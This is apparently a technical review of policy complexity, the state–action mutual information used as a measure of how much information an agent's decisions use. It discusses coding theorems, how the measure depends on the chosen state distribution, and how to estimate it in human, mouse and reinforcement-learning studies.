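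Most agents can't wait for a block of states, because they must act in one state before they see the next. Information theorists study how many bits a single decision requires, and call this problem channel simulation. The encoder and decoder share random numbers that are independent of the state. The encoder sees the state and sends a string of bits, as short as possible on average. The decoder must use the string and the shared random numbers to produce an action with exactly the probabilities π(a|s).

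The participant who is right 70 percent of the time is a simple example. With probability 0.4, the shared random numbers pick one of the four keys with equal probability, and the encoder sends nothing. Otherwise, the encoder sends 2 bits that name the best key. The best key is then chosen with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7, as required, and the average message is 1.2 bits long. Flamich, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Information, Optimal Channel Simulation and Lossy Source Coding*, prove a lower limit on the average message length of any such scheme, which they call functional information. For this policy the limit is exactly 1.2 bits, so no scheme can use a shorter average message. A single decision therefore needs nearly twice the 0.643 bits that the policy information suggests.

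Li and El Gamal (2017) showed in *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems* that, for any policy, a single decision can be encoded with an entropy at most log₂(I + 1) + 4 bits above I(S;A). Li (2026) reduced this excess to less than log₂(I + 2) + 1 bits in *The Optimal Constant for One-Shot Channel Simulation and Strong Functional Representation Lemma*. Using whole binary digits can add up to one more. A policy that uses 100 bits per decision therefore needs fewer than 109 digits, which is less than 9 percent extra. The bound is of little use for small tasks, because it allows about 4 digits for the 70 percent policy when 2 are enough to name any key. Flamich and colleagues note that the logarithmic excess is unavoidable in general, because some channels need nearly all of it.

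The excess per decision shrinks toward zero as more decisions are encoded together. Another of Li's bounds implies that 100 decisions with the 70 percent policy, encoded together, need fewer than 70 digits on average, or less than 0.70 per decision, which is close to the limit of 0.643. The theorem is therefore a reasonable guide for a system that makes many decisions in parallel, but it can considerably understate how many digits an agent needs when it makes simple decisions one at a time.

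The theorem also places no limit on the size of the encoder or decoder. In a block code, the decoder holds a codebook that lists an action sequence for every possible message. At 0.643 bits per decision, a codebook for 100 decisions has about 2^64 entries, or more than 10^19. The rate includes only the message sent from encoder to decoder, not the storage for this codebook.

Policy complexity also doesn't measure how much an agent must store to know which action to take in each state. Gershman and Lai also describe it as the amount of memory needed to specify a policy, but the coding theorem does not support this description if memory includes the stored rule. Suppose an agent has learned which of four keys is correct for each of a million images, with no pattern to the answers and each key correct equally often. Storing the answers takes 2 million bits, but the agent's policy complexity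 is 2 bits per decision, the same as for an agent that has learned only four images, each with a different key.

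## Choosing what counts as the state and which states are averaged over

In the image task, the state is one of four images, and the experimenters decide how often each one appears. The state is harder to specify for a robot with a camera. It could be the camera image, the robot's position in the room or the activity inside its neural network, and the robot partly determines which states it meets. Mutual information depends on the joint distribution of two variables or, equivalently, on an input distribution and a channel (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Information measures*). A policy is only the channel, so to calculate its complexity in bits we also have to choose a state variable and a state distribution P(s). Different choices can give very different values for the same policy.

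### Relabelling, merging and adding detail

Relabelling the states does not change the policy complexity. If we number the four images in a different order, or compress each one without losing information, every probability in the formula stays the same.

Merging states can only lower policy information or leave it unchanged. Let f(S) be the group to which state S belongs. The chain rule for mutual information gives the exact loss:

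I(S;A) = I(f(S);A) + I(S;A|f(S)).

The last term is the information the exact state adds about the action once we know the group, and it is never negative. Suppose we record only whether the image was one of the first two or the last two. Policy information then falls from 2 bits to 1 for a participant who always presses the best key, and from 0.643 bits to 0.278 for the participant who is right 70 percent of the time.

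Merging states doesn't change policy complexity if the agent behaves identically in them. The participant who confuses images 1 and 2 has a policy complexity of 1.5 bits whether we count those images as one state or two. With a deterministic policy, we can keep merging until there is one state for each action. Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019), in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, reject this kind of merging as a way to simplify a task for a learning program, because it can make learning harder and isn't available when the policy to be imitated is partly random. Neither objection matters for measurement, where it is enough to merge states with identical rows in the policy table.

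Adding detail to the state does not increase policy information if the policy ignores that detail. Suppose each image is given a border in one of sixteen equally likely colors, chosen independently of the image. The entropy of the state rises from 2 bits to 6, but if the participant ignores the border, her policy information stays the same. *Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) gives the example of a car's lane-keeping system, which may receive millions of bits from a camera but needs only a few bits about the car's orientation in the lane.

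A detail can still be informative about the action when the agent ignores it. Suppose the border is green for image 1 and red for the other three, and a participant always presses the best key without ever looking at the border. If we recorded only the border color, we would find 0.81 bits of mutual information between it and her key presses. A positive value therefore doesn't show that the agent uses the variable we recorded.

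### Observations, simulator states and internal representations

Consider a program that plays a simulated game and has no memory. The simulator's state X produces an observation O, such as a screen image. The program's network turns O into an internal representation Z, which determines the probabilities of the actions. Each variable affects the action only through the next one, so the data-processing inequality applies. It holds that processing a signal cannot add information about where the signal came from, and here it gives

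I(X;A) ≤ I(O;A) ≤ I(Z;A).

If the screen image is an exact function of the simulator's state, and the representation is an exact function of the image, all three have the same mutual information with the action. The choice matters when there is noise. Suppose a robot is in one of two equally likely positions, its sensor reports the right one 90 percent of the time, and the robot always takes the action that suits the reading. The mutual information between reading and action is 1 bit, but between position and action it is only 0.53 bits. The 1-bit value better measures how much information the robot's decisions use, while the 0.53-bit value better measures how well its actions track its real position. Noise inside the network can also make the values differ, because I(Z;A) then includes the action's dependence on that noise.

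A different quantity, I(O;Z), measures how much the representation Z retains about the observation. It is an upper bound on I(O;A), because the observation affects the action only through Z, but it can be far larger. A network that copied the whole image into its representation and then always took the same action would have a large I(O;Z) and an I(O;A) of zero. Eysenbach and colleagues limit a quantity of this kind, the information between a sequence of states and the corresponding sequence of representations, so the bits they report are not directly comparable with values of I(S;A).

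The state can also include the time step T. Adding it can never lower the value, since

I(S,T;A) = I(S;A) + I(T;A|S).

If the policy takes no account of the time, the last term is zero. An agent that pressed key 1 on odd trials and key 2 on even trials, whatever the image, would have a policy information of zero with the image as the state, but 1 bit if the state also included the trial number. (An agent that remembers earlier observations raises the similar question of whether its state should include its history.)

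Including the time step in the state can give a different result from calculating the information separately at each time step and averaging. Suppose an agent always starts in the same place and follows a fixed route through four positions, making a different move at each. Over the whole route, the mutual information between its states and actions is 2 bits. But at any one time step only one position is possible, so the mutual information at each step is zero, and so is the average.

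### The same policy under different frequencies

The state distribution can matter even more than the state variable. Take the policy with a different action for each of four states. If the states are equally frequent, its policy information is 2 bits. Now suppose that the first state occurs 97 percent of the time and each of the others 1 percent of the time. The policy is deterministic, so its policy information is the entropy of its actions:

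−0.97 log₂ 0.97 − 3 × 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.242 bits.

The agent responds to each state exactly as before, but the value has fallen by 88 percent. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* estimates action entropy from the actions taken in 50 episodes (complete runs of a task), so its estimates also depend on how often each situation arose in those runs.

| Policy | Equal frequencies | Frequencies 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | Highest value for any frequencies |
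|---|---|---|---|
| Same key for every image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A different key for each image | 2 | 0.242 | 2 |
| Images 1 and 2 share a key | 1.5 | 0.161 | 1.585 |
| Right key 70 percent of the time, each other key 10 percent | 0.643 | 0.049 | 0.643 |

All values are in bits. Only the constant policy has the same value in every column, because its actions don't depend on the state.

Changing the frequencies can also reverse which of two policies is more complex. When all images are equally frequent, the policy of the participant who confuses images 1 and 2 has a complexity of 1.5 bits, while pressing key 2 for image 2 and key 1 for everything else has a complexity of 0.81 bits. If images 1 and 2 each appear 49 percent of the time and the others 1 percent each, the values are 0.16 and 1.00 bits.

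### Which frequencies to use

In a laboratory task, the experimenter sets the state distribution P(s) and can vary it to test theories of human choice. For an agent that moves through its environment, P(s) can be defined in several ways.

Many reinforcement-learning programs learn repeatedly from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. Leibfried and Grau-Moya approximate the marginal action distribution by averaging over the states in this buffer. This is convenient, but the buffer also contains states that earlier versions of the policy visited, so the estimate combines the current policy's responses with a mix of states that partly depends on how those earlier versions acted.

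**Visits during use.** To measure how much information an agent uses in practice, we should weight each state by how often the finished policy visits it in the environment where the agent will operate. If the agent runs indefinitely, the natural choice is the stationary distribution, the state frequencies that stay the same from one step to the next. If the task has a beginning and an end, we can run the policy many times and count the visits to each state, as Wu and Sims do with 100 evaluation episodes after training. These frequencies may change if the agent moves to a new environment, and its policy information may then change even though its policy has not.

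**Discounted visits.** Reinforcement learning often gives less weight to later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps in the future by γ^t, where γ is a number slightly below 1. Weighting states in the same way gives

P(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(state at time t is s), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The discounted state distribution is the one we would get if the episode had a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step, so it gives more weight to early states. Suppose a robot goes north for 10 steps and then east for 90, with its position as the state. If every step counts equally, its policy information is 0.47 bits. With γ = 0.99 it is 0.61 bits, and with γ = 0.9 it is 0.93 bits. In theory, the method of Grau-Moya and colleagues requires discounted frequencies, but their program samples undiscounted ones. They acknowledge that this common practice biases the estimate.

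We can also average over a fixed reference distribution of states, which doesn't depend on the policy being measured. This makes policies easier to compare, because any difference must come from their responses. A fixed distribution also simplifies optimization, which is why Tishby and Polani used one. Abel and colleagues weight states by how often they are visited by an expert the agent is meant to imitate, with later visits discounted. However, a different agent may spend most of its time in states the expert rarely visits.

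It can be hard to find a sensible reference distribution for complicated bodies. Leibfried and Grau-Moya reject a fixed distribution for simulated robots because of what they call the problem of admissible states. A robot's state includes the position and speed of every joint, and many combinations of these numbers may be physically impossible. Weighting all combinations equally could make much of the result depend on states that never occur.

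### The highest value over all frequencies

Another way to avoid choosing frequencies is to take the highest policy information that any state distribution could give. This is the channel capacity of the policy:

C(π) = max I(S;A), taken over all distributions P(s).

Yeung (2012) notes in *The Blahut-Arimoto Algorithms* that this quantity involves only the channel. It differs from an agent's capacity limit, which applies to all the policies the agent could have.

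For a fixed policy, mutual information is a concave function of P(s). TU Berlin's *Convexity Properties* says this makes it possible to compute capacity, the maximum over P(s), because a method that keeps improving P(s) cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. A version of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm finds this maximum. It multiplies each state's weight by 2^D, where D is the divergence of P(a|s) from P(a), rescales the weights to sum to 1, recomputes P(a), and repeats.

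For the participant who confuses images 1 and 2, the divergences with equal weights are 1, 1, 2 and 2 bits. The factors are therefore 2, 2, 4 and 4, and the new weights are 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3. The three keys she uses are now equally frequent, and her policy information is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. Every row now has the same divergence from P(a), so the algorithm has found the maximum after one round.

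Cao and Tomamichel (2022) study how quickly the information falls as the weights move away from those that achieve capacity. The general property they describe is that the loss grows at least as fast as the square of the distance. For the policy with a different action in each of four states, small departures from equal frequencies reduce the information only slightly. Raising the first state's frequency from 25 to 28 percent, and lowering the other three equally, reduces it by only 0.003 bits. Raising it to 40 percent, a change five times as large, reduces the information by 0.078 bits, or about 23 times as much.

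Capacity has a serious weakness as a measure of complexity. For a deterministic policy, it is log₂ of the number of different actions the agent ever takes. An agent that goes left in one state out of a million and right in all the others has a capacity of 1 bit, the same as an agent that has to choose carefully between left and right at every step. If we allow a neural network to receive any pattern of pixels as input, almost every action will probably be triggered by some meaningless pattern, and the capacity will be close to its highest possible value. Restricting the maximum to distributions that the agent could encounter helps. *Extremization*, a set of course notes, defines capacity over a chosen set of input distributions, but someone still has to choose that set.

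### When the agent chooses its own states

An agent that moves around can reduce its policy information by avoiding difficult situations, without changing how it responds to them. Suppose a building has a long corridor, where the right action is always "forward," and a group of junctions. The junctions are of four equally frequent kinds, each with a different right action, one of which is "forward." An agent that spends nearly all its time among the junctions has a policy information of about 2 bits.

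Now suppose the agent changes its behavior at the entrance to the junctions, so that it spends 96 percent of its time in the corridor. It still makes the same moves as before at every junction, but overall it now goes forward 97 percent of the time and makes each of the other moves 1 percent of the time. Its policy information is therefore 0.242 bits, if we leave out the rare decisions at the entrance.

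Eysenbach and colleagues found this kind of avoidance in two simulated driving tasks that rewarded fast driving without collisions. Agents trained to use fewer bits overtook fewer cars, and in a version where they had to stay in their lane, they left more distance to the car in front. Agents used more bits per observation when another car was within 15 meters, so those that kept more than 30 meters away avoided using these extra bits. These bits measure information in the agent's internal representation, not I(S;A), but any information penalty that depends on the states an agent visits creates the same incentive.

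The lower value is correct if we want to know how much information the agent uses in daily operation, because a driver who keeps her distance needs to attend to less, but it is misleading if we want to know whether the agent has learned simpler responses. We can separate changes in the agent's responses from changes in how often it visits each state by calculating the new policy's information with the old policy's state frequencies. In the building example, this gives about 2 bits again, so the whole reduction came from avoiding the junctions. The method requires observing or simulating the new policy in states it now seldom visits, where its behavior may be poorly trained.

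### What the average misses in rare states

An agent may have learned a goal that differs from the intended one but leads to the same actions in almost every state the agent has encountered. For example, a robot meant to go to the exit might have learned to go to a green lamp, because the lamp nearly always marks the exit. The two goals lead to different actions only when the lamp is somewhere else.

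We can calculate how much such a difference could change policy information. Suppose two policies agree except in a set of states that occur with total probability ε, and that we use the same state distribution for both. By the chain rule, policy information is the sum of two parts. One is the information that the action carries about whether the state is in this set, which is at most H(ε), the entropy of a coin with probability ε of heads. The other is the average information within the two groups of states, weighted by how often each group occurs. For the common states this is identical under both policies, and for the rare states it is at most log₂|A|. The difference between the policies can therefore be no more than

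H(ε) + ε log₂|A|.

With four actions, this is 0.10 bits if the policies disagree in 1 percent of states, and 0.013 bits if they disagree in 0.1 percent. An estimate based on ordinary runs could easily miss such a small difference. If one wrong turn leads the robot into a different part of the building, the states it visits afterwards may change the value more, but the responses that reveal the goal still contribute little.

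Some measures exclude rare states by design. When Abel and colleagues count the states an agent needs, they leave out those with probability below a chosen threshold. This is reasonable when the aim is to represent the task compactly, but it would omit the states that matter in the lamp example.

Giving rare states more weight makes their contribution visible, but it may not reveal which goal the agent has. Suppose we test the robot only where the exit is on one side and the lamp on the other, with both arrangements equally frequent. A robot that goes to the exit turns left in one arrangement and right in the other, so its policy information is 1 bit. A robot that goes to the lamp makes the opposite turn every time, so its policy information is also 1 bit, and we can tell the two apart only by looking at which way they turn in each arrangement.

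### What to report with the number

Two values of policy information are comparable only if we know how each was obtained. A report should state:

- **The state variable.** This includes whether it is an observation, a simulator state or an internal representation, whether it contains the time step or earlier observations, and which states the researchers merged.
- **The actions.** If they are continuous, the report should give the width of the bins, since merging actions can lower the value just as merging states can.
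- **The state distribution.** The report should name the policy and environment that produced the visits, the number of episodes and any discounting.
- **The marginal action distribution.** It should come from the same states as the rest of the calculation, and the report should say so if it does not.
- **The units.** Values may be in bits or nats, and per decision or per episode. At 0.3 bits per decision, an episode of 1,000 decisions uses 300 bits.

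The marginal action distribution, P(a), is the easiest item to overlook. Wu and Sims define policy complexity using the states that the policy itself visits, and in their grid worlds the state is the agent's location. They estimate P(a) with a moving average of the agent's actions during learning, and average the policy cost over the evaluation episodes. If the action frequencies change in evaluation and the moving average does not yet reflect this, the golden formula implies that the result will tend to be too high. In the four-state example with frequencies of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, using a P(a) from a period when the states were equally frequent would give 2 bits instead of 0.242.

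## Measuring people and animals from their recorded choices

Researchers never know a person's policy exactly. They estimate policy information from recorded trials by counting how often each action followed each state. With few trials, chance patterns can look like dependence on the state, so the choice of estimator matters.

### Estimating policy information from counts

Suppose a participant sees each of three images 30 times, and each image has a different correct key. For each image, she presses the correct key 20 times and each of the two wrong keys 5 times. The plug-in estimate is H(A) − H(A|S), calculated as if these proportions were her true probabilities. H(A) is 1.585 bits and H(A|S) is 1.252 bits, so the estimate is 0.333 bits.

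Plug-in estimates tend to be too high. Someone who ignored the images would still, by luck, press key 1 a little more often for one image than for another, and the formula counts every such difference as information. If N is the number of trials, the average excess is about

(|S| − 1)(|A| − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits.

The formula comes from a standard test of independence. When actions don't depend on states, 2N ln 2 times the plug-in estimate approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with mean (|S| − 1)(|A| − 1). With three images, three keys and 90 trials, the excess averages 0.032 bits, and about one block in twenty gives an estimate above 0.076 bits. The excess is smaller for people who never press certain keys for certain images, because a key with zero probability produces no accidental counts.

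Most of the studies in this section use an estimator named after Marcus Hutter, which starts from a prior distribution over possible tables of probabilities. The prior is a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, which in effect adds α imaginary trials to every cell of the count table. The estimate is the average mutual information of all possible tables, weighted by their probability given the data. Each image in Gershman and Lai's task had only one rewarded key, so they set α to 0.1, which favors tables with most of their probability in a few cells. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* uses an α of 0.01 and computes the mutual information of the average policy instead of averaging the mutual information.

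| Counts for each of three images | Plug-in | Average information, α = 0.1 | Information of average policy, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0.031 | 0 |
| Right key 20, wrong keys 5 and 5 | 0.333 | 0.357 | 0.333 |
| Right key 30, wrong keys 0 and 0 | 1.585 | 1.523 | 1.576 |

With α = 0.1, the estimator lowers the measured policy complexity of a participant who makes no mistakes but raises it for one who presses keys at random. Many of the plausible tables contain some dependence between states and actions, and none can have negative mutual information, so the estimate is positive even when the counts are exactly equal. Random pressing would also produce unequal counts in practice, and the average estimate would be about 0.06 bits, roughly twice the excess of the plug-in method.

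The action-subsampling study chose α so that participants' rewards would not lie above the reward-complexity frontier. No policy can lie above the frontier, so this is a sensible check on the estimator. But because α was chosen this way, the absence of points above the frontier is not evidence for the theory.

Comparing the estimate with estimates from shuffled data is a useful safeguard with any estimator. The analyst keeps the images in their original order, shuffles the key presses, and recomputes the estimate. Repeating this a thousand times shows what values to expect from someone who pressed each key as often as the participant did but ignored the images. If the original value is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, the actions probably depend on the state.

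Subtracting the average shuffled value removes most of the bias for a nearly random policy, but it overcorrects for a nearly deterministic one. The estimate for the participant who made no mistakes would drop from the correct 1.585 bits to 1.553. Shuffling can also give misleading results if one image appears mainly early in the session and the participant's favorite key changes over time. Shuffling presses only within short runs of trials reduces this problem.

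Learning causes a different error, which more trials can't fix. The counts of 20, 5 and 5 could come from someone who guessed for the first half of the block and made no mistakes in the second. Her policy information was zero in the first half and 1.585 bits in the second, an average of 0.79, but the table combining both halves gives 0.333. Liu and colleagues avoid most of this error by training participants first and excluding those trials from the analysis. Lai and Gershman also track complexity during learning in a moving window of 30 trials. The short window follows changes better, but it raises the plug-in excess for three images and three keys to about 0.10 bits.

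### Three tasks that favor simple policies

Lai and Gershman ran the most direct test of whether people compress their policies, with 200 people recruited online. In each of three tasks, participants learned which of three keys to press for each of three images, and earned a bonus based on how many responses they got right. Every task had a control condition and a test condition with the same average and maximum rewards, and the researchers preregistered their analyses.

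**State frequency.** In the control condition, all images were equally frequent. In the test condition, one image appeared in 60 percent of trials and the other two in 20 percent each. The correct key for the common image is therefore the most frequent action overall, and the optimal policy favors frequent actions. When participants see one of the other images, they should press this key more often than the other wrong key, even though the other wrong key is no worse.

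In the control condition, each image had its own correct key. In the test condition, two of the three images had two correct keys each, and one key was correct for all three.

In both conditions, two of the three images had the same correct key, but participants had 2 seconds to respond in the control condition and 1 second in the test condition.

The table gives the effect of each test condition as Cohen's d, which here is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the change across participants. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

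| Measure | State frequency | Shared actions | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy complexity | no clear change | fell, 0.20 | fell, 0.50 |
| Average reward | rose, 0.34 | rose, 0.89 | fell, 0.49 |
| Conditional action entropy | fell, 0.40 | fell, 0.70 | rose, 0.39 |
| Response time | fell, 0.36 | fell, 0.50 | fell, 0.88 |
| Preference for the frequent key | 0.25 and 0.15 | 0.31 and 0.34 | 0.32 |

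The last row is the most informative. When one image was more common, participants tended to press its key when they made mistakes on the other two. When two keys were equally good, they preferred the one that worked for every image. The shorter time limit made them press the shared key more often for the one image where it was wrong, but their mistakes on the other two images did not clearly change. None of these preferences appeared in the corresponding control comparisons.

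The rise in reward in the first task is weaker evidence. The test condition had 150 trials and the control condition 90, and all the extra trials showed the common image, so participants had more practice with it.

Another result from the shared-actions task fits the theory less well. Pressing the shared key was a best response to every image and needed no information about the state, so a participant who minimized complexity would have ended at zero bits. But complexity was only slightly lower than in the control condition, and it rose a little during the task in both conditions. People seem to have kept responses that worked without looking for the simplest policy that would earn the same reward.

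The preference for the shared key was much stronger in participants with low complexity, with a correlation of −0.82. This partly follows from how the two are defined, since anyone who presses one key for every image has both a strong preference and a complexity of zero. Among participants with below-average complexity, those with a stronger preference also gained more reward from the test condition (a correlation of 0.79). The other participants showed no such relationship.

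Lai and Gershman also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which 40 people learned different numbers of images. When people pressed a wrong key, they chose the frequent one more often than the others, however many images they were learning. This preference grew slightly, though not steadily, as the number of images increased.

### Time, money and mental cost

In the time-limit task, hurrying people lowered their policy complexity. The theory explains this by treating the state as a string of binary digits that a person reads at a constant rate before acting, so response time should rise linearly with complexity. In all six conditions of Lai and Gershman's experiment, participants with higher complexity were slower, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67. These correlations are weaker evidence than the effect of the time limit, because attentive people may both take longer and respond more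 accurately.

If using more information takes more time, the best level of complexity depends on how else that time could be used. Liu and colleagues tested this by varying the gap between trials in blocks that lasted about three minutes. Suppose a response takes 0.5 seconds. Taking another 0.1 seconds reduces the number of trials by 17 percent if the next image appears immediately, but by only 4 percent if there is a 2-second gap. Participants should therefore use more information when the gap is longer, and they did.

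The first of four experiments had 97 participants and used gaps of 0, 0.5 or 2 seconds. The second, with 99 participants, varied the number of images between 2, 4 and 6, and the third, with 153, used 2, 6 or 7. The fourth offered 119 participants either 2.5 cents or 0.025 cents for most correct responses, and fixed the length of each trial so that they gained nothing by answering quickly. Policy complexity was higher with more images and with larger rewards.

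These results count against a fixed capacity that people always use in full, which would keep complexity the same in every condition. They also count against people who care only about reward per unit of time, because participants consistently used less information than would have maximized it. Liu and colleagues therefore added a mental cost, and assumed that people choose the policy information I that maximizes

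[V(I) − cost(I)] / [response time(I) + gap],

where V(I) is the reward on the frontier. They compared three forms of cost: none, a linear cost θ₁I, and a quadratic cost θ₁I + θ₂I². The table shows how well each model predicted data left out of the fit. Higher scores are better.

| Experiment | No cost | Linear cost | Quadratic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: gap between trials | −403.7 | 133.9 | 161.8 |
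| 2: number of images, up to 6 | −417.6 | −141.6 | −104.8 |
| 3: number of images, up to 7 | −862.0 | −256.3 | −222.4 |
| 4: size of reward | −520.4 | −276.1 | −149.3 |

The quadratic cost predicted best every time, so each additional bit seems to have a higher cost than the one before. But most of the improvement came from including any cost at all. In the first three experiments, adding a linear cost raised the score by 276 to 606 points, and making it quadratic added only 28 to 37 more. A linear cost is therefore a reasonable first approximation. The comparison doesn't establish that the true curve is quadratic, because it included no other curved form.

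The fourth experiment favored the quadratic cost most strongly, by 127 points, but it also required an extra assumption. In the low-reward condition, the best and worst performance differed by less than 1 cent in total, so little that, judged purely on the money, participants should have used no information. They used some anyway. To fit the models, the researchers assumed that a correct response in this condition felt worth 75 percent as much as one in the high-reward condition. They acknowledge that this assumption was ad hoc, and they planned all the modeling of mental cost after collecting the data.

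A curved cost leaves the frontier unchanged but changes which point on it a person should choose. When trials have a fixed length, the best point is where the reward from one more bit equals the cost of that bit. With a linear cost, the frontier's slope at this point is θ₁ in every task. With a quadratic cost, the slope is θ₁ + 2θ₂I, so people who already use a lot of information need a larger reward for each additional bit. An apparent capacity limit may therefore be a point where people choose to stop, although complexity was still rising between six and seven images.

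### When there are many possible actions

People who face a long list of options usually consider only a few. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* studies how this habit interacts with limits on policy complexity. In the experiment, 75 people saw one of six images and chose among seven keys. Six of the keys each earned 1 point for one image and lost 0.18 points for the others. The seventh, a safe key, always earned 0.2 points. Participants had 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds to respond and lost a point if they were late.

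With more time, participants used more information, pressed a wider range of keys, relied less on the safe key and earned more. Each additional bit of complexity was associated with about 0.27 seconds of extra response time. The number of different keys a participant used also predicted response time, but once complexity was controlled for, this effect was small and depended on how many times a key had to be pressed to count as used. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that people respond more slowly when they have more alternatives. Based on this study, policy complexity may largely explain why.

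Considering fewer actions limits the reward a person can earn at a given complexity, and this limit matters more as complexity rises. In simulations with 16 states and 32 actions, considering mainly actions that are good on average worked well when both complexity and the number of actions considered were low, provided the agent then chose the best policy using those actions. The advantage disappeared when the agent corrected statistically for having sampled good actions too often.

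Thirteen of the 75 participants did much worse than the theory allows for. Always pressing the safe key requires no information about the image and earns 0.2 points per trial. These participants earned 0.15 or less. They used six or seven different keys, and their policies had low complexity. Pressing all seven keys at random would earn 0.04 points.

A limit on information cannot explain such behavior, because the safe policy is simpler and better. Simulated agents with inaccurate estimates of what each key earned produced similar results, so these participants may not have learned the rewards. Excluding these participants did not change the study's main conclusions.

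The estimates for this group are also unreliable. With six images, seven keys and 96 trials, someone pressing keys at random would get a plug-in estimate of about 0.2 bits on average, even though the true value is zero, and the study's estimator barely corrects for this. Some of these participants may therefore have ignored the image.

### How close to the frontier people and animals come

In several of these tasks, people can get close to the frontier fairly easily. In the image task, anyone who makes every kind of mistake equally often is on the frontier, including someone who remembers the right key on some trials and guesses evenly on the rest. The image task comes from the first experiment of Liu and colleagues, and their third and fourth experiments have the same structure. Their finding that participants were close to the frontier therefore does little to distinguish policy compression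 from ordinary forgetting or inattention.

Gershman and Lak's mice faced a less symmetric task. The patterns they had to locate varied in contrast, giving nine possible stimuli. In each block of trials, correct responses to one side earned twice as much water as those to the other. Over 55 sessions, the median shortfall from the frontier was 3.1 percent. A few sessions were above the frontier, which no policy can exceed, so the estimation error was not negligible compared with the shortfall.

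Adding a bias toward the more frequent response also clearly improved the fit of a model of the mice's choices. However, the source of the limit is uncertain. A mouse that cannot see a faint pattern will respond to it less consistently, so its policy information will be low even if it has plenty of capacity for choosing actions.

Gershman and Lai examined how far below the frontier people fall, using data from 49 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 36 healthy people. Participants learned which of three keys was correct for each of two to six images. Patients had lower policy complexity. They were also further below the frontier on average, especially when there were more images. But a single curve relating reward to complexity described both groups better than a separate curve for each.

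The patients therefore seem to have been at a lower point on the same curve. Gershman and Lai suggest that their apparent insensitivity to reward may partly reflect a preference for less effort, in which case it would not necessarily be an impairment. The data don't establish this, because a smaller capacity could put patients at the same points. Both groups also lay below the frontier, so each could have earned more reward with the same policy complexity.

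In both groups, people with lower complexity fell further short of the frontier, with correlations of about −0.6. Some of this may be due to estimation error, because the frontier for three images with three different keys rises very steeply near zero complexity. A person who presses keys at random has zero complexity and is right 33 percent of the time, which puts her on the frontier. But if the estimator puts her complexity at 0.06 bits, where the frontier is 47 percent, she appears to fall 14 percentage points short.

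The researchers attribute the shortfall to imperfect learning. They simulated a program that learned by trial and error with a penalty on policy cost. Participants whose choices fitted a faster rate of policy change tended to be further from the frontier, and this rate was higher in patients. However, the program learned more slowly than people did and did not reproduce the increase in the shortfall as the number of images grew.

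The study also found that average complexity did not rise steadily with the number of images, whereas Liu and colleagues found higher complexity with larger sets. The number of keys may explain the difference. The patients and controls always had three keys, which limits complexity to 1.58 bits. In the later experiments, each image had its own best key, so the maximum complexity rose from 1 bit for two images to 2.81 bits for seven.

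### Policy cost and dopamine

A brain that learns to prefer simple policies needs some signal that penalizes complex ones. Dopamine neurons are a natural place to look, because their activity after a reward resembles a prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Gershman and Lak proposed that the signal also subtracts the policy cost:

prediction error = reward − expected reward − log[π(a|s)/P(a)].

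An action that depends heavily on the state would then receive less reinforcement than an equally rewarding one that the animal often takes in any state. The formula would explain why the mice's dopamine responses were smaller after choices with a higher policy cost.

The mouse's confidence could instead explain this result. Choices tend to have a high policy cost when the stimulus is easy to see, which is also when the mouse is more confident of a reward. An expected reward produces a smaller dopamine response. The analysis accounted for the average reward for each choice and stimulus, but a mouse's confidence can vary between presentations of the same stimulus. The data also came from only five mice, so the many recorded trials provide limited evidence about mice in general.

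Gershman and Lak concluded in their 2024 preprint that the smaller dopamine responses make behavior less sensitive to rewards. They omitted this claim from the abstract of the *Journal of Neuroscience* version (2025) and instead reported that neural and behavioral sensitivity to reward were positively correlated across sessions. The correlation was 0.33 in the preprint, and it does not show which influences the other.

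### Other explanations of the preference for frequent actions

The preference for frequent actions is the strongest behavioral evidence for policy compression. Lai and Gershman compared five versions of policy compression with three rival models, none of which predicted this preference. Two of the rivals were standard reinforcement-learning models that learn a separate value for each action in each state. The third, RLWM, combines such learning with a working memory that stores recent outcomes exactly but forgets them over time and holds only a few images.

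In simulations, the compression models were easy to distinguish from the rivals. When the researchers generated artificial data from one compression model and fitted all eight models to it, the rivals scored an average of 7,863 points worse on the Bayesian information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of compression, because the models fitted choices and response times together, and the two families used different response-time equations.

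The compression models were much harder to tell apart. The best three scored within 72 points of one another on the artificial data, and the method could not reliably identify which model had produced the data. The scores were also close on the participants' data. The researchers preferred a version that adjusts the trade-off parameter β according to both a capacity limit and a desired level of reward, mainly because its simulated learning curves looked most like people's. The experiment therefore supports the idea that action frequency influences choice somewhat, but it can't show whether people have a fixed β, a capacity limit or a target for reward.

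RLWM is also only one way to model limited memory. When an image is lost from its working memory, the stored values for all keys become equal again, so forgetting produces even guesses. People who forget might instead guess the key that has been right most often. In the state-frequency task, suppose someone who forgets chooses key 1 with probability 0.6 and the other two keys with probability 0.2 each, matching how often each is right. On the two less common images, she will then press key 1 three times as often as the other wrong key. Policy compression predicts the same ratio for anyone who presses the keys with these overall frequencies.

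This guessing model also predicts that people with lower policy complexity will prefer the frequent key more strongly, because they guess more often and make more mistakes of both kinds. A habit of repeating frequent key presses could have a similar effect, and Lai and Gershman accept that motor habits and other kinds of repetition may contribute to their results.

The theories make different predictions for people who use very little information. Someone who guesses in proportion to how often each key is right will press key 1 on about 60 percent of trials, however often she forgets. Under optimal compression, the share of key 1 rises toward 100 percent as complexity approaches zero, because a person with no information about the image does best by always pressing it. Comparing how often participants with different levels of complexity press each key would therefore help to distinguish frequency-matched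 guessing from optimal compression.

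## Estimating the measure for deep reinforcement learning agents

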